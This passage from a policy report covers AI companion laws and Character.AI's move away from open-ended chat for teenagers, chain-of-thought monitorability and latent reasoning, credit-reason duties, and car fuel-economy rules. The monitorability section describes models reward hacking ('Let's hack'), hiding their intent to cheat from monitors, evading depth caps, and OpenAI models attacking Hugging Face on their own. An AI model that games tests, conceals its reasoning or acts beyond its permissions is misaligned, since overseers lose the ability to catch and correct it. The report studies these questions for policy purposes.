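| Notice that the system is AI | EU: by the first interaction. New York: at the start, then every three hours. Washington: every hour for minors | The interaction has a clear start and a measurable length |
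| Break or usage reminder | Oregon: every three hours for minors. China: every two hours for users who show signs of dependence | Use is continuous |
| Time limit | California 2027: one hour a session and two hours a day for minors, unless a parent changes it | Use divides into sessions |
| Crisis referral | All twelve state companion laws | Users express distress in words |
| Limit on memory | California 2027: off by default for minors. New York 2026: no use of a minor's personal details from earlier sessions | Conversations are separate from one another |
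| Ban on certain statements | California 2027: no romantic interest, claims of emotion or excessive flattery towards minors | The system addresses the user in language |
| Easy exit | China: by button, keyword or voice command | The user can end the interaction |
| Risk assessment | California 2027 and China | Nothing about conversation |

Most of these features require a conversation with a beginning and an end, in which the user puts thoughts into words. None strictly requires text. New York, for example, lets companies give the notice aloud.

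A voice device can blur those boundaries. Suppose a companion in a teenager's bedroom makes a short remark every 20 minutes for 15 hours. If each remark starts a new interaction, a three-hour reminder is never due. If the whole day is one interaction, the device must give several reminders, mostly when nobody is talking to it. Gluck notes a similar problem in SB 243, which doesn't specify how long a pause must be to reset the timer. A time limit would also do little here. If each exchange lasted 30 seconds, the teenager would use less than 25 minutes of California's two-hour daily allowance, even though the companion talked to them throughout the day.

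Crisis referral works in any format where the user speaks or types, but it works badly if the system can't recognise indirect expressions of despair, and it fails if the user never tells the system anything.

California's change of law also appears to leave a six-month gap. SB 243 requires a break reminder every three hours for users whom the operator knows to be minors. Adam's Law deletes that duty when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but operators don't have to provide the replacements until 1 July.

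### One companion in four formats

A developer could build an AI companion that remembers what users tell it about their lives, asks how they are feeling, and talks to them like a close friend. The developer could sell it as a chat app, a video game character or a voice device, or use the same model to run an agent that never talks to its user. The agent would read the user's calendar and messages, then book outings, order food and reply to friends on the user's behalf. The table applies SB 243 and New York's 2025 law to each version.

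| Format | California SB 243 | New York's 2025 law | Risk compared with the chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Covered | Covered | Same |
| Game character that talks about anything | Covered | Covered | About the same |
| Game character that talks only about the game | Excluded | Probably not covered | Lower, but not zero |
| Voice device | Covered | Covered | Similar, perhaps higher |
| Agent without conversation | Not covered | Not covered | Different |

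A chatbot character in a video game falls outside California's law only if the developer prevents it from discussing mental health, self-harm, sexual content and anything unrelated to the game. New York's law probably wouldn't cover such a character either, because it couldn't sustain a dialogue about personal matters. These restrictions remove much of the danger, since the character can't encourage a player to self-harm. But it could still keep a lonely player online by saying that the village felt empty without them. And if the player typed that they wanted to die, neither law would require the game to show a crisis line.

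The voice device remains covered in both states because it sustains a relationship. Oregon might not cover it, although the risk would be the same and a voice could even make the relationship feel more real.

The agent falls outside both laws because it doesn't converse with its user. It can't flatter the user or profess love, so the risks that legislators had in mind mostly disappear, but others could replace them. An agent that inferred that its user was tired might repeatedly decline invitations, leaving the user more isolated. If the user's messages to friends suggested a suicide plan, neither law would require the company to respond. The EU's disclosure duty would protect the friends who received the agent's messages, but it wouldn't address the user's isolation.

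New York's 2026 law has no exclusion for games, so for minors it would cover even the restricted game character. It could also affect harmless games, because it bans output suggesting that the system is a fictional character that is alive or has human emotions. Read literally, the ban would stop an AI-generated villager from telling a 15-year-old player that it was afraid of a dragon. Gluck told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that the law leaves unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

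A game studio could avoid the problem by writing the villager's lines in advance, because a fixed script is not generative AI. The law would then push the studio back to an older technique. The game would probably be safer in one respect, since the studio could check every line before release, but players would lose characters that respond to what they say.

### How Character.AI changed its product

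Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters that other users have created. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* reports her claim that he had fallen in love with one of its chatbots and that it urged him to "come home" when he was struggling with suicidal thoughts. Character.AI already displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. This is only one case, but it suggests people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is not a person.

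Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. That month the company introduced a separate model for teenagers and a notification after an hour of use, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective. In September more families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children.

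California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors an AI companion foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours. On 28 October, two US senators proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors.

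Character.AI announced the next day that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower that limit over time. The company said it was responding to news reports and to regulators' questions, including about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if content filters worked perfectly.

On 25 November it introduced Stories, a form of interactive fiction. A teenager picks characters and a premise, the system generates a scene, and the teenager picks what happens next from a set of options. Stories still uses generative AI, but a teenager choosing between options can't confide in a character or steer a long private conversation.

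### Lawsuits or statutes?

California's SB 243 is unlikely to have been the main cause of Character.AI's decision. It allows companies to offer open-ended companions to minors as long as they provide disclosures, reminders, a crisis protocol and measures against sexual content. New York's first law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, doesn't require companies to exclude minors either. Character.AI also did not limit its decision to users in those two states, as it might have if it only wanted to comply with their laws.

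The lawsuits gave Character.AI a stronger reason to change its app than SB 243 did. The law lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A jury in a wrongful-death case could award millions, and a notice on the screen isn't a sufficient defense by itself. The judge's ruling also meant the company could be liable for the app's design. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, along with Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders.

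The threat of stricter statutes may also have mattered, since legislators had come close to banning some companions for minors in California and had just proposed a national ban. The company was facing this threat, the lawsuits and the regulators' questions when it announced its decision, so nobody can tell how much each contributed without internal company documents. The change can be attributed to legal pressure in general, but not to any statute then in force.

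Adam's Law will give other companies a direct statutory reason to exclude minors too. Eichen and Leong explain that an operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. An operator that admits them must also assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, undergo independent audits, provide parental controls, and test its interface with children and parents. For a company with few teenage users, excluding them will often be cheaper.

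OpenAI kept its teenage users. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that the company launched a version with additional protections in August 2026, while it faced a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people. The governor signed Adam's Law about three weeks later, but the law could still have influenced the product because companies could read the bill while it was before the legislature. The Assembly committee records that the bill built on a ballot measure that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had proposed and then dropped. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. If ChatGPT for Teens resembles what the law requires, that may be partly because OpenAI helped to shape the law.

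A separate version for teenagers is not necessarily safe. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). This result doesn't show whether the new version is safer than the ordinary ChatGPT that teenagers would otherwise have used. To find out, testers would have to run the same conversations through both.

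### What teenagers did next

No published study appears to have followed the teenagers who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI. Some may have spent less time with chatbots, while others may have given a false age or moved to one of the many other chatbot apps. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers in autumn 2025, 9% said they used Character.AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT.

Losing a companion can itself be upsetting. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users mourned the companion they had known. Replika's users were mostly adults, and its change was sudden. Character.AI gave teenagers nearly four weeks' notice, so the effect on them may have been milder.

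A good way to measure the age limit's effects would be to survey people just below and just above 18 about loneliness, self-harm and their use of all chatbots. The two groups are similar in most respects, but only the older one can use open-ended chat on Character.AI. If the 17-year-olds' use of Character.AI fell and their use of other companions rose by a similar amount, that would suggest the risk had moved to another company. The survey would have to ask about real ages, because some 17-year-olds will have registered as adults.

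Researchers may have little time left to study Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and that two days later a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. It is not clear whether the loss of teenage users contributed to the bankruptcy. Character.AI had said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, but that figure depended on knowing their ages.

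### Is an age limit a design change?

Critics argue that an age limit changes who may use a product but leaves its design unchanged. Adults on Character.AI kept the same open-ended companions, and a vulnerable teenager gets access to them on turning 18. Ambrose (2026) also criticizes age verification and blanket bans, calling them ineffective ideas borrowed from social media rules, in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care in place of voluntary commitments like Character.AI's. Such a duty could apply to a companion in any format.

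The reply is that open-ended chat was itself the dangerous feature. If long, private conversations can harm teenagers even when every message passes the filter, a better filter won't solve the problem, but replacing the conversation with a set of choices might. On this view, Stories changes the product more fundamentally than a break reminder or a crisis notice does.

The reply is right about the product teenagers now get. Stories is probably safer than what it replaced, for those who stay on the app and give their real age, because it removes the main way a character could draw a teenager into a dependent relationship. But the age limit did not improve the product for adults, and there the critics are right. The limit may even have removed a reason to improve that product, since a company that excludes minors no longer has to make its companions safe enough for them.

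The new laws could still change what adults use. Adam's Law lets an operator skip age checks if it gives every user most of the protections meant for children. New York's 2026 law bars operators from offering the banned features to anyone whose age they haven't checked. A small company that finds age checks too expensive, or expects adults to refuse them, might therefore remove simulated romance and long-term memory for everyone. A large company can more easily afford the checks and keep separate versions for adults and children.

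## Could safety rules keep AI reasoning readable?

The rules described so far mostly change designs as a side effect, but some AI safety researchers want to deliberately steer them toward readable reasoning. A model's chain of thought is in ordinary language, so people and monitoring software can read it and intervene before the model acts. Newer designs can do more of that reasoning in a model's internal numbers, which nobody can yet read reliably. A rule could discourage those designs, but a badly written one could also make the remaining written reasoning more misleading.

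### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which does one round of calculation. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 rounds in sequence, each building on the last, before it has to write a token and read it back in at the first layer to continue. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chain of thought thus serves as working memory. If a problem is hard enough, some intermediate results have to pass through the text.

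People can usually read those results because the model learned to write from human text. During reinforcement learning, developers mainly reward the final answer, so training puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look innocent. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

This makes written reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting tested. Written reasoning also helps investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) reports the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's view that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could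 piece together what had happened.

Models reason in readable text because developers wanted better answers, and the transformer's limits meant that getting them required writing out intermediate steps. Nobody designed models this way for safety. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) attributed it to luck.

### How latent reasoning works

In latent reasoning, a model carries its intermediate results forward as internal numbers instead of words. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published an early example, Coconut, in December 2024. They built it from GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019. Coconut feeds the numbers from its last layer straight back in as the next input, so it keeps information that it would lose by reducing them to one of about 50,000 tokens.

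The researchers first trained the model on written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with latent ones a few at a time. They compared it with versions of GPT-2 they had trained to reason in writing or to answer immediately.

| Test | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.5% | 42.9%, using 25 tokens | 34.1%, using 8 |
| ProntoQA (simple logic) | 93.8% | 98.8%, using 93 tokens | 99.8%, using 9 |
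| ProsQA (logic with many possible paths) | 76.7% | 77.5%, using 49 tokens | 97.0%, using 14 |

Coconut needed far fewer steps on all three tests, and it did much better on ProsQA. The researchers say this is because one internal state can represent several possible next steps, while a written word commits the model to one. On school mathematics, Coconut did worse than written reasoning. It was also slow to train, because the model must compute latent steps one after another, whereas ordinary training handles all the positions in a text at once. Anyone checking its work would see the answer but not the steps.

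Much of the later work uses looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) reports that fairly small looped models have solved Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and that researchers have begun scaling the design up to general-purpose language models.

*OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published by The Information in September 2026, revealed that OpenAI had built looping into the model it released as GPT-6 Astra. Kahn explains that the method can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, but leaves part of the reasoning outside the written text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth, meaning how much calculation it can do before it has to write something, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone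 so concerned about it?*). On that figure, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

### How quickly readability is weakening

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It reports that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than it expected.

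One AISI test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before solved problems that would take about six. These times are estimates of difficulty, but rounding alone can't explain a nearly sevenfold increase.

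Looping may explain only part of that increase. Pachocki had predicted that monitoring would become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and a later study by his company, OpenAI, partly supports him. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, but also when developers make certain changes to the architecture. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. A rule about architecture could therefore slow the loss of readable reasoning, but probably couldn't stop it.

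### What companies and laws now require

Korbak and colleagues, who included Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and use them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They said a developer considering an architecture without a readable chain of thought should weigh that loss and, if it releases the model, record its decision. They also suggested that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if readability declined during training. They did not ask for a ban, and they accepted that a large improvement in a model's behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability.

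The issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also recommends developing and publishing such tests. OpenAI goes further in one respect by describing monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Pachocki said that strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring was a core research goal and that OpenAI had limited the looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible. But his figure describes only that model and is not a limit for the next one.

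According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the safety measures that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice can use include "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" and cleaning the training data. Signatories can choose other measures, so they have no duty to keep reasoning readable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that under the Code, the reporting Korbak and colleagues requested becomes a filing to the AI Office, which the public may never see.

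California's SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But developers can only report deception they notice. A developer that can't read its model's reasoning might notice less and so have less to report, which gives developers the wrong incentive. None of the three state frontier laws or the prominent 2026 bills appears to require readable reasoning.

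### The case for a mandate

Keeping a model's reasoning readable is a burden on its developer, though the benefit goes largely to everyone else. Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this burden the "monitorability tax" in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI's researchers found that a developer can replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor, but this uses more inference compute. A compute threshold already favours that substitution, so it may unintentionally encourage readable reasoning.

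Competition can make developers give up readability even when they would all prefer to keep it. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year from readable models. Each year, a company that switches to latent reasoning takes $20 million of business from a rival that hasn't, but loses $10 million to accidents that monitoring would have prevented.

| | Rival stays readable | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
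| Company stays readable | $100 million | $80 million |
| Company switches | $110 million | $90 million |

The company earns $10 million more by switching, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both switch and each earns $90 million. A rule that bound them both would leave each $10 million better off, before counting any harm to the public. If the tax were small, a voluntary agreement might be enough. Delaney and colleagues argue that the larger the tax, the more likely governments will need to act, perhaps through an international agreement.

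In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) also argue on legal grounds that AI undermines accountability if it can't be monitored, and that developers shouldn't sacrifice scrutiny for capability. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, since the investigators would have had much less evidence if the models hadn't written out their reasoning.

A mandate would need a test that engineers can apply. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed measuring *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of calculation a model can carry out without passing through readable text. An ordinary 100-layer transformer has a depth of 100, counting in layers for simplicity. If its developer runs the middle 50 layers three times, the depth is 50 + (3 × 50) = 200. If the model instead feeds its final state back 20 times before writing a word, as Coconut does, the depth is 21 × 100 = 2,100. A cap at twice the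 depth of GPT-4 would allow a design like Astra and rule out a large version of Coconut.

Developers could evade such a cap by having the model write a few uninformative words between loops, which would lower the official depth without revealing much of the model's reasoning. The cap would also miss hidden ability that comes from better training. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore proposes starting with disclosure. Companies would report the depth of all their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and outside evaluators would verify the figures. Companies could also, or instead, report whether a new method improves unwritten reasoning much more than it improves overall ability.

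Redwood Research's evaluators wouldn't need to see the architecture. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false figures. Covering prototypes matters because a company can more easily abandon an unreadable design before it has built a product on it.

### Does the writing show the real process?

A mandate would achieve little if the written reasoning were unrelated to what the model does. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible explanation that left out the real cause of the answer.

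Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete, but argue that a monitor needs only enough information to catch serious misbehaviour. They add that a harmful plan requiring many steps is harder to leave out of the chain of thought than a hint in a quiz question. A model can use a hint without writing out any working, but it has to store intermediate results somewhere if a calculation is too long for its layers to complete in one pass.

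This reply holds for today's hardest tasks, but AISI's result weakens it. If a model can do work that would take a student 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, it could also work out many more harmful plans unseen. Written reasoning that looks harmless is then weak evidence that a model is safe, though an openly stated plan to cheat is still good evidence that it isn't. A mandate should therefore require developers to test what their models can do without written reasoning, and to rely on the chain of thought only for tasks harder than that.

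### Could a mandate reward reasoning that only looks good?

If regulators penalised companies for alarming chains of thought, companies would train their models to stop producing them. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about its intention to cheat continued to cheat but stated the intention less often. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing users the full chain of thought because the legal and reputational risk could push companies to make it look safe.

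A rule could avoid some of this by forbidding developers to train on a monitor's verdicts, and by not punishing them for what the monitor finds. Developers may also be able to train for informative reasoning without telling the model what a monitor wants. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, have a model produce several pairs of reasoning and answer for the same question. They then score each pair by how much more likely the answer is after its own reasoning than after the average of the whole group:

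score = log [ p(answer | own reasoning) ÷ average p(answer | each reasoning) ]

They also divide by the answer's length. Suppose there are four pairs, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the score is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after every piece of reasoning, the score would be zero, because reading the reasoning would not help predict the answer. A further penalty discourages the model from giving its words new private meanings.

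The method partly worked. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, which saved tokens but lowered its monitorability score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the savings. In another, they tested the method on a small coding model that had learned to conceal its cheating. A monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

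The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, so a regulator couldn't yet require this method and trust it. The first experiment also shows that readability can decline without a change in architecture, just because a company wants shorter, cheaper reasoning, and a ban on latent reasoning wouldn't prevent that.

### Could a mandate block a more inspectable design?

US car rules once required an approved type of headlamp while better ones were on sale abroad, and a law requiring written reasoning could similarly keep AI developers from adopting a better method. Engineers might learn to read a model's internal numbers more reliably than they can now trust its prose. Coconut, which reasons in such numbers instead of words, offers limited evidence for this. Given a problem about a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, its first latent step translated into the tokens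 "180" and "9", the two intermediate products a person might calculate. The model was tiny and the sum was easy, but the result shows that latent reasoning can sometimes be read.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that leading systems must keep their chains of thought monitorable, but suggests that developers might train a second model to translate reasoning that people can't read. Korbak and colleagues write that committing firmly to today's form of reasoning could rule out useful safety methods, such as correcting a model's reasoning directly during training.

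The best rule would let developers use any architecture if they can show that overseers catch at least as much misbehaviour as they would with a readable model. Redwood Research proposes trials in which one team tries to get the model to complete a harmful side task covertly while another team tries to catch it. Such trials are expensive, and developers of new designs would bear the burden of proof. That seems acceptable because a mistake would leave people unable to check the system at all. Small companies with unusual designs would, however, find the rule hardest to meet.

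For now, verified disclosure is easier to justify than a ban. It puts little burden on developers, would reveal early any move towards latent reasoning, and doesn't require legislators to guess which design will be easier to inspect.

### What happened when lenders had to give reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required US lenders that turn someone down to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

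Traditional scorecards suit this duty well. The lender assigns points to each fact about an applicant and uses the total to decide the application. If an applicant loses 40 points for missed payments, 25 for high card balances and 5 for a short credit history, the lender can report the first two as the main reasons. In a more complex model, the effect of one fact depends on many others, so the lender needs extra software to estimate which facts mattered.

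The law has clearly influenced some designs. The credit bureau Equifax developed a neural network called NeuroDecision and constrained it so that each factor could push the score in only one direction. More missed payments, for example, could never raise it. Equifax marketed the constraint as a way to produce the reasons the law requires. But the law did not keep all credit models simple. The online lender Upstart has used machine-learning models with more than 1,000 variables under the same rule. Lenders that kept scorecards also had other motives, since scorecards are cheap and stable, and bank supervisors expect lenders to validate their models. No study appears to have separated the law's effect from these other motives.

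Interpretable models seem to have been only slightly less accurate than complex ones on ordinary credit data. Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) compared a standard statistical model with a more complex one, a random forest, on millions of US mortgages. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the standard model ranked the defaulter as riskier about 85% of the time, and the random forest about 86%. In a 2018 competition run by the scoring company FICO, a team including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin built a fully interpretable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

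Upstart's results suggest that lenders could lose more by using simpler models. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law for many lenders, reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. However, Upstart's model also used education and employment data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's complexity.

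The duty to give reasons still applies, however complex the model. The Bureau confirmed this in 2022, and in 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample list when the real one wasn't on it. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, not the guidance.

The 2023 warning shows that lenders can also produce explanations that only look good. But a credit reason is fairly easy to check. An examiner can lower the card balance on a refused application, run the model again, and see whether the score improves. Korbak and colleagues suggest checking AI in a similar way, by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. This check would be much harder to apply to an agent that takes thousands of actions than to a model that produces one score.

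## What did car rules do to the design of cars?

Lenders rarely publish their scoring models, so outsiders can say little about how the duty to give reasons changed them. Cars are easier to study because anyone can look up a car's weight, size and fuel consumption. US governments have regulated car safety since the 1960s and fuel economy since the 1970s. Several of these rules described cars as engineers built them at the time, and manufacturers' responses are well documented.

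### Why a family car could count as a truck

Congress passed the first fuel-economy law in 1975, after an oil embargo. The resulting Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards apply to the average of all the vehicles a company sells in a year, so a single model can miss the target. From 1990 to 2010 the target for passenger cars was 27.5 miles per gallon. Light trucks had a lower target, mainly because farmers and builders needed them for work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) kept it at 20.7 from 1996 to 2004.

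The legal definition of a light truck depended on the vehicle's features, not on how its owner used it. A vehicle qualified if the owner could remove the rear seats to leave a flat cargo floor. It also qualified if it had either four-wheel drive or a loaded weight above 6,000 pounds, and met four of five measurements such as ground clearance.

Chrysler's PT Cruiser, which went on sale in 2000, was a small retro-styled hatchback with removable rear seats and a flat floor, so it counted as a truck. It did roughly 26 miles per gallon in the official test. As a car it would have lowered its maker's average, but as a truck it raised it. Suppose a company sells 900,000 trucks that average 20.3 miles per gallon, just short of the target, and then adds 100,000 vehicles that do 26. The law averages fuel used per mile, so the new figure is

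1,000,000 ÷ (900,000 ÷ 20.3 + 100,000 ÷ 26) ≈ 20.8 miles per gallon

The company now meets the target without improving any of its other trucks.

Removable seats are useful regardless of the rule, so the PT Cruiser doesn't prove the rule determined its design. Subaru's Outback is a clearer case. In January 2004 the *New York Times* reported that Subaru was raising the ground clearance of its Outback sedan and wagon so that they would count as light trucks. Drivers would use the new versions as they had used the old ones.

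The rule's role in the rise of the sport utility vehicle (SUV) is less clear. Light trucks, the class that includes most SUVs, grew from about a fifth of new passenger vehicles in 1975 to about half in the early 2000s. Fuel was cheap for most of the 1990s, and many buyers liked a high seat and plenty of room. Other laws also favoured trucks. A 25% tariff protected American manufacturers from imported trucks, and a federal tax on inefficient vehicles applied only to cars. When fuel prices jumped in 2008, buyers quickly turned to smaller cars. SUVs have also become about half of new car sales in Europe, which has no comparable truck class for family vehicles.

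Many Americans would therefore have bought SUVs even without the rule. Its influence is easier to see in details such as the Outback's ground clearance and in the decline of the large station wagon. A wagon had to meet the car target, while a minivan that carried the same family could qualify as a truck.

The shift made roads more dangerous for people outside the larger vehicles. The economist Michelle White estimated in 2004 that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoided, there were at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people. Light trucks also had weaker safety rules for years. Regulators required head restraints in new cars from 1969 but in light trucks only from 1991.

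In 2013 Mark Jacobsen, another economist, isolated more of the rule's own effect by modelling which vehicles people would buy under different standards. With separate targets for cars and trucks, he estimated the harm to safety at 33 cents per gallon of fuel saved. With a single standard for both, he estimated almost no change in deaths. Congress cut the fine for missing the targets to zero in July 2025, so car companies now have little legal reason to care whether a vehicle counts as a car or a truck.

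### Limits that loosen as a car gets heavier or larger

A single target for every car would be much harder to meet for a large car than for a small one. Many governments therefore let the target vary with size or weight. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, write such a rule as

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is the car's fuel economy, a is the attribute that adjusts the target, such as weight, κ is a constant, and σ(a) falls as a rises. A carmaker can comply by raising e or by raising a. The steeper the slope of σ, the more it gains from extra weight, and the cheaper weight is to add, the more of it the company will add.

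In Japan the target falls in steps. These are three of the weight bands for 2015:

| Weight of car | Required fuel economy |
|---|---|
| 1,081 to 1,195 kg | 18.7 km per litre |
| 1,196 to 1,310 kg | 17.2 km per litre |
| 1,311 to 1,420 kg | 15.8 km per litre |

A hypothetical car that weighs 1,150 kg and travels 17.8 km on a litre of fuel misses its target by 0.9 km per litre. If the manufacturer adds 46 kg of equipment, the car might burn more fuel and travel only 17.4 km per litre, but it would pass because it moves into the next weight band, which has a lower target.

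To find out how often this happened, Ito and Sallee used the clustering method that could also show whether AI developers avoid compute thresholds. According to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, they found that carmakers clustered their models at the weights where each easier target began. They estimate that the policy made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg.

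There is strong evidence that the rules caused the clusters. Customers have no reason to prefer a car of 1,196 kg to one of 1,190 kg, and the clusters moved when the government moved the steps.

The added weight made crashes more dangerous for other road users. In 2014 the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer used US crash records to estimate that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 47%. Scaled down, that estimate implies that an extra 110 kg, or about 240 pounds, raises the risk by roughly 10%. If one vehicle in ten gained that much, the risk to people in the cars that get hit, averaged over all such crashes, would rise by about 1%. The heavier car gives its own occupants some extra protection, which partly offsets this. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the added crash risk causes losses of $1 billion a year.

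In the study's simulations, the weight-based standard was more efficient than a flat one when companies couldn't trade compliance credits, because it spread the cost of compliance more evenly. The flat standard did better when a company that beat the target could sell its surplus credits to one that missed it, as US carmakers already can.

The United States adjusts a vehicle's fuel economy target according to its footprint, the area between its four wheels. In 2012 the target was about 36 miles per gallon for a Honda Fit, with a footprint of 40 square feet, and about 29 for a Chrysler 300, with a footprint of 53. Regulators had two good reasons to choose footprint. Resources, a publication of the think tank Resources for the Future, explains that a weight-based target takes away the benefit of using lighter materials, because a lighter car faces a tighter limit. The old flat target also raised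 safety concerns because it rewarded companies for selling smaller cars. A National Academy of Sciences committee estimated in 2002 that the shrinking of American cars in the 1970s and early 1980s, some of it due to the fuel rules, had led to 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993.

But companies can also enlarge a vehicle's footprint. *Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (Whitefoot and Skerlos, 2012) modelled carmakers that could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology or give up some acceleration. Science & Enterprise reports that vehicles grew in 20 of the 21 scenarios. The modelled average footprint in 2014 was 1 to 16 square feet larger, which lowered fuel economy by 1 to 4 miles per gallon. In *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), Skerlos compares the extra emissions to those of three to ten coal-fired power plants.

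Actual growth was near the bottom of that range and took longer. Between 2011 and 2022, the average footprint increased by about 4%, or roughly two square feet, while cars fell from 65% to 40% of sales, according to Resources. The average rises when buyers switch from cars to trucks, even if no individual model grows, so the footprint rule probably explains only part of the increase. The forecast correctly identified the incentive, but the evidence that companies acted on it is much weaker than in Japan. Cost may be part of the reason, because moving a car's wheels further apart means redesigning much of it, while adding weight is easy.

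### A good headlamp that stayed compulsory too long

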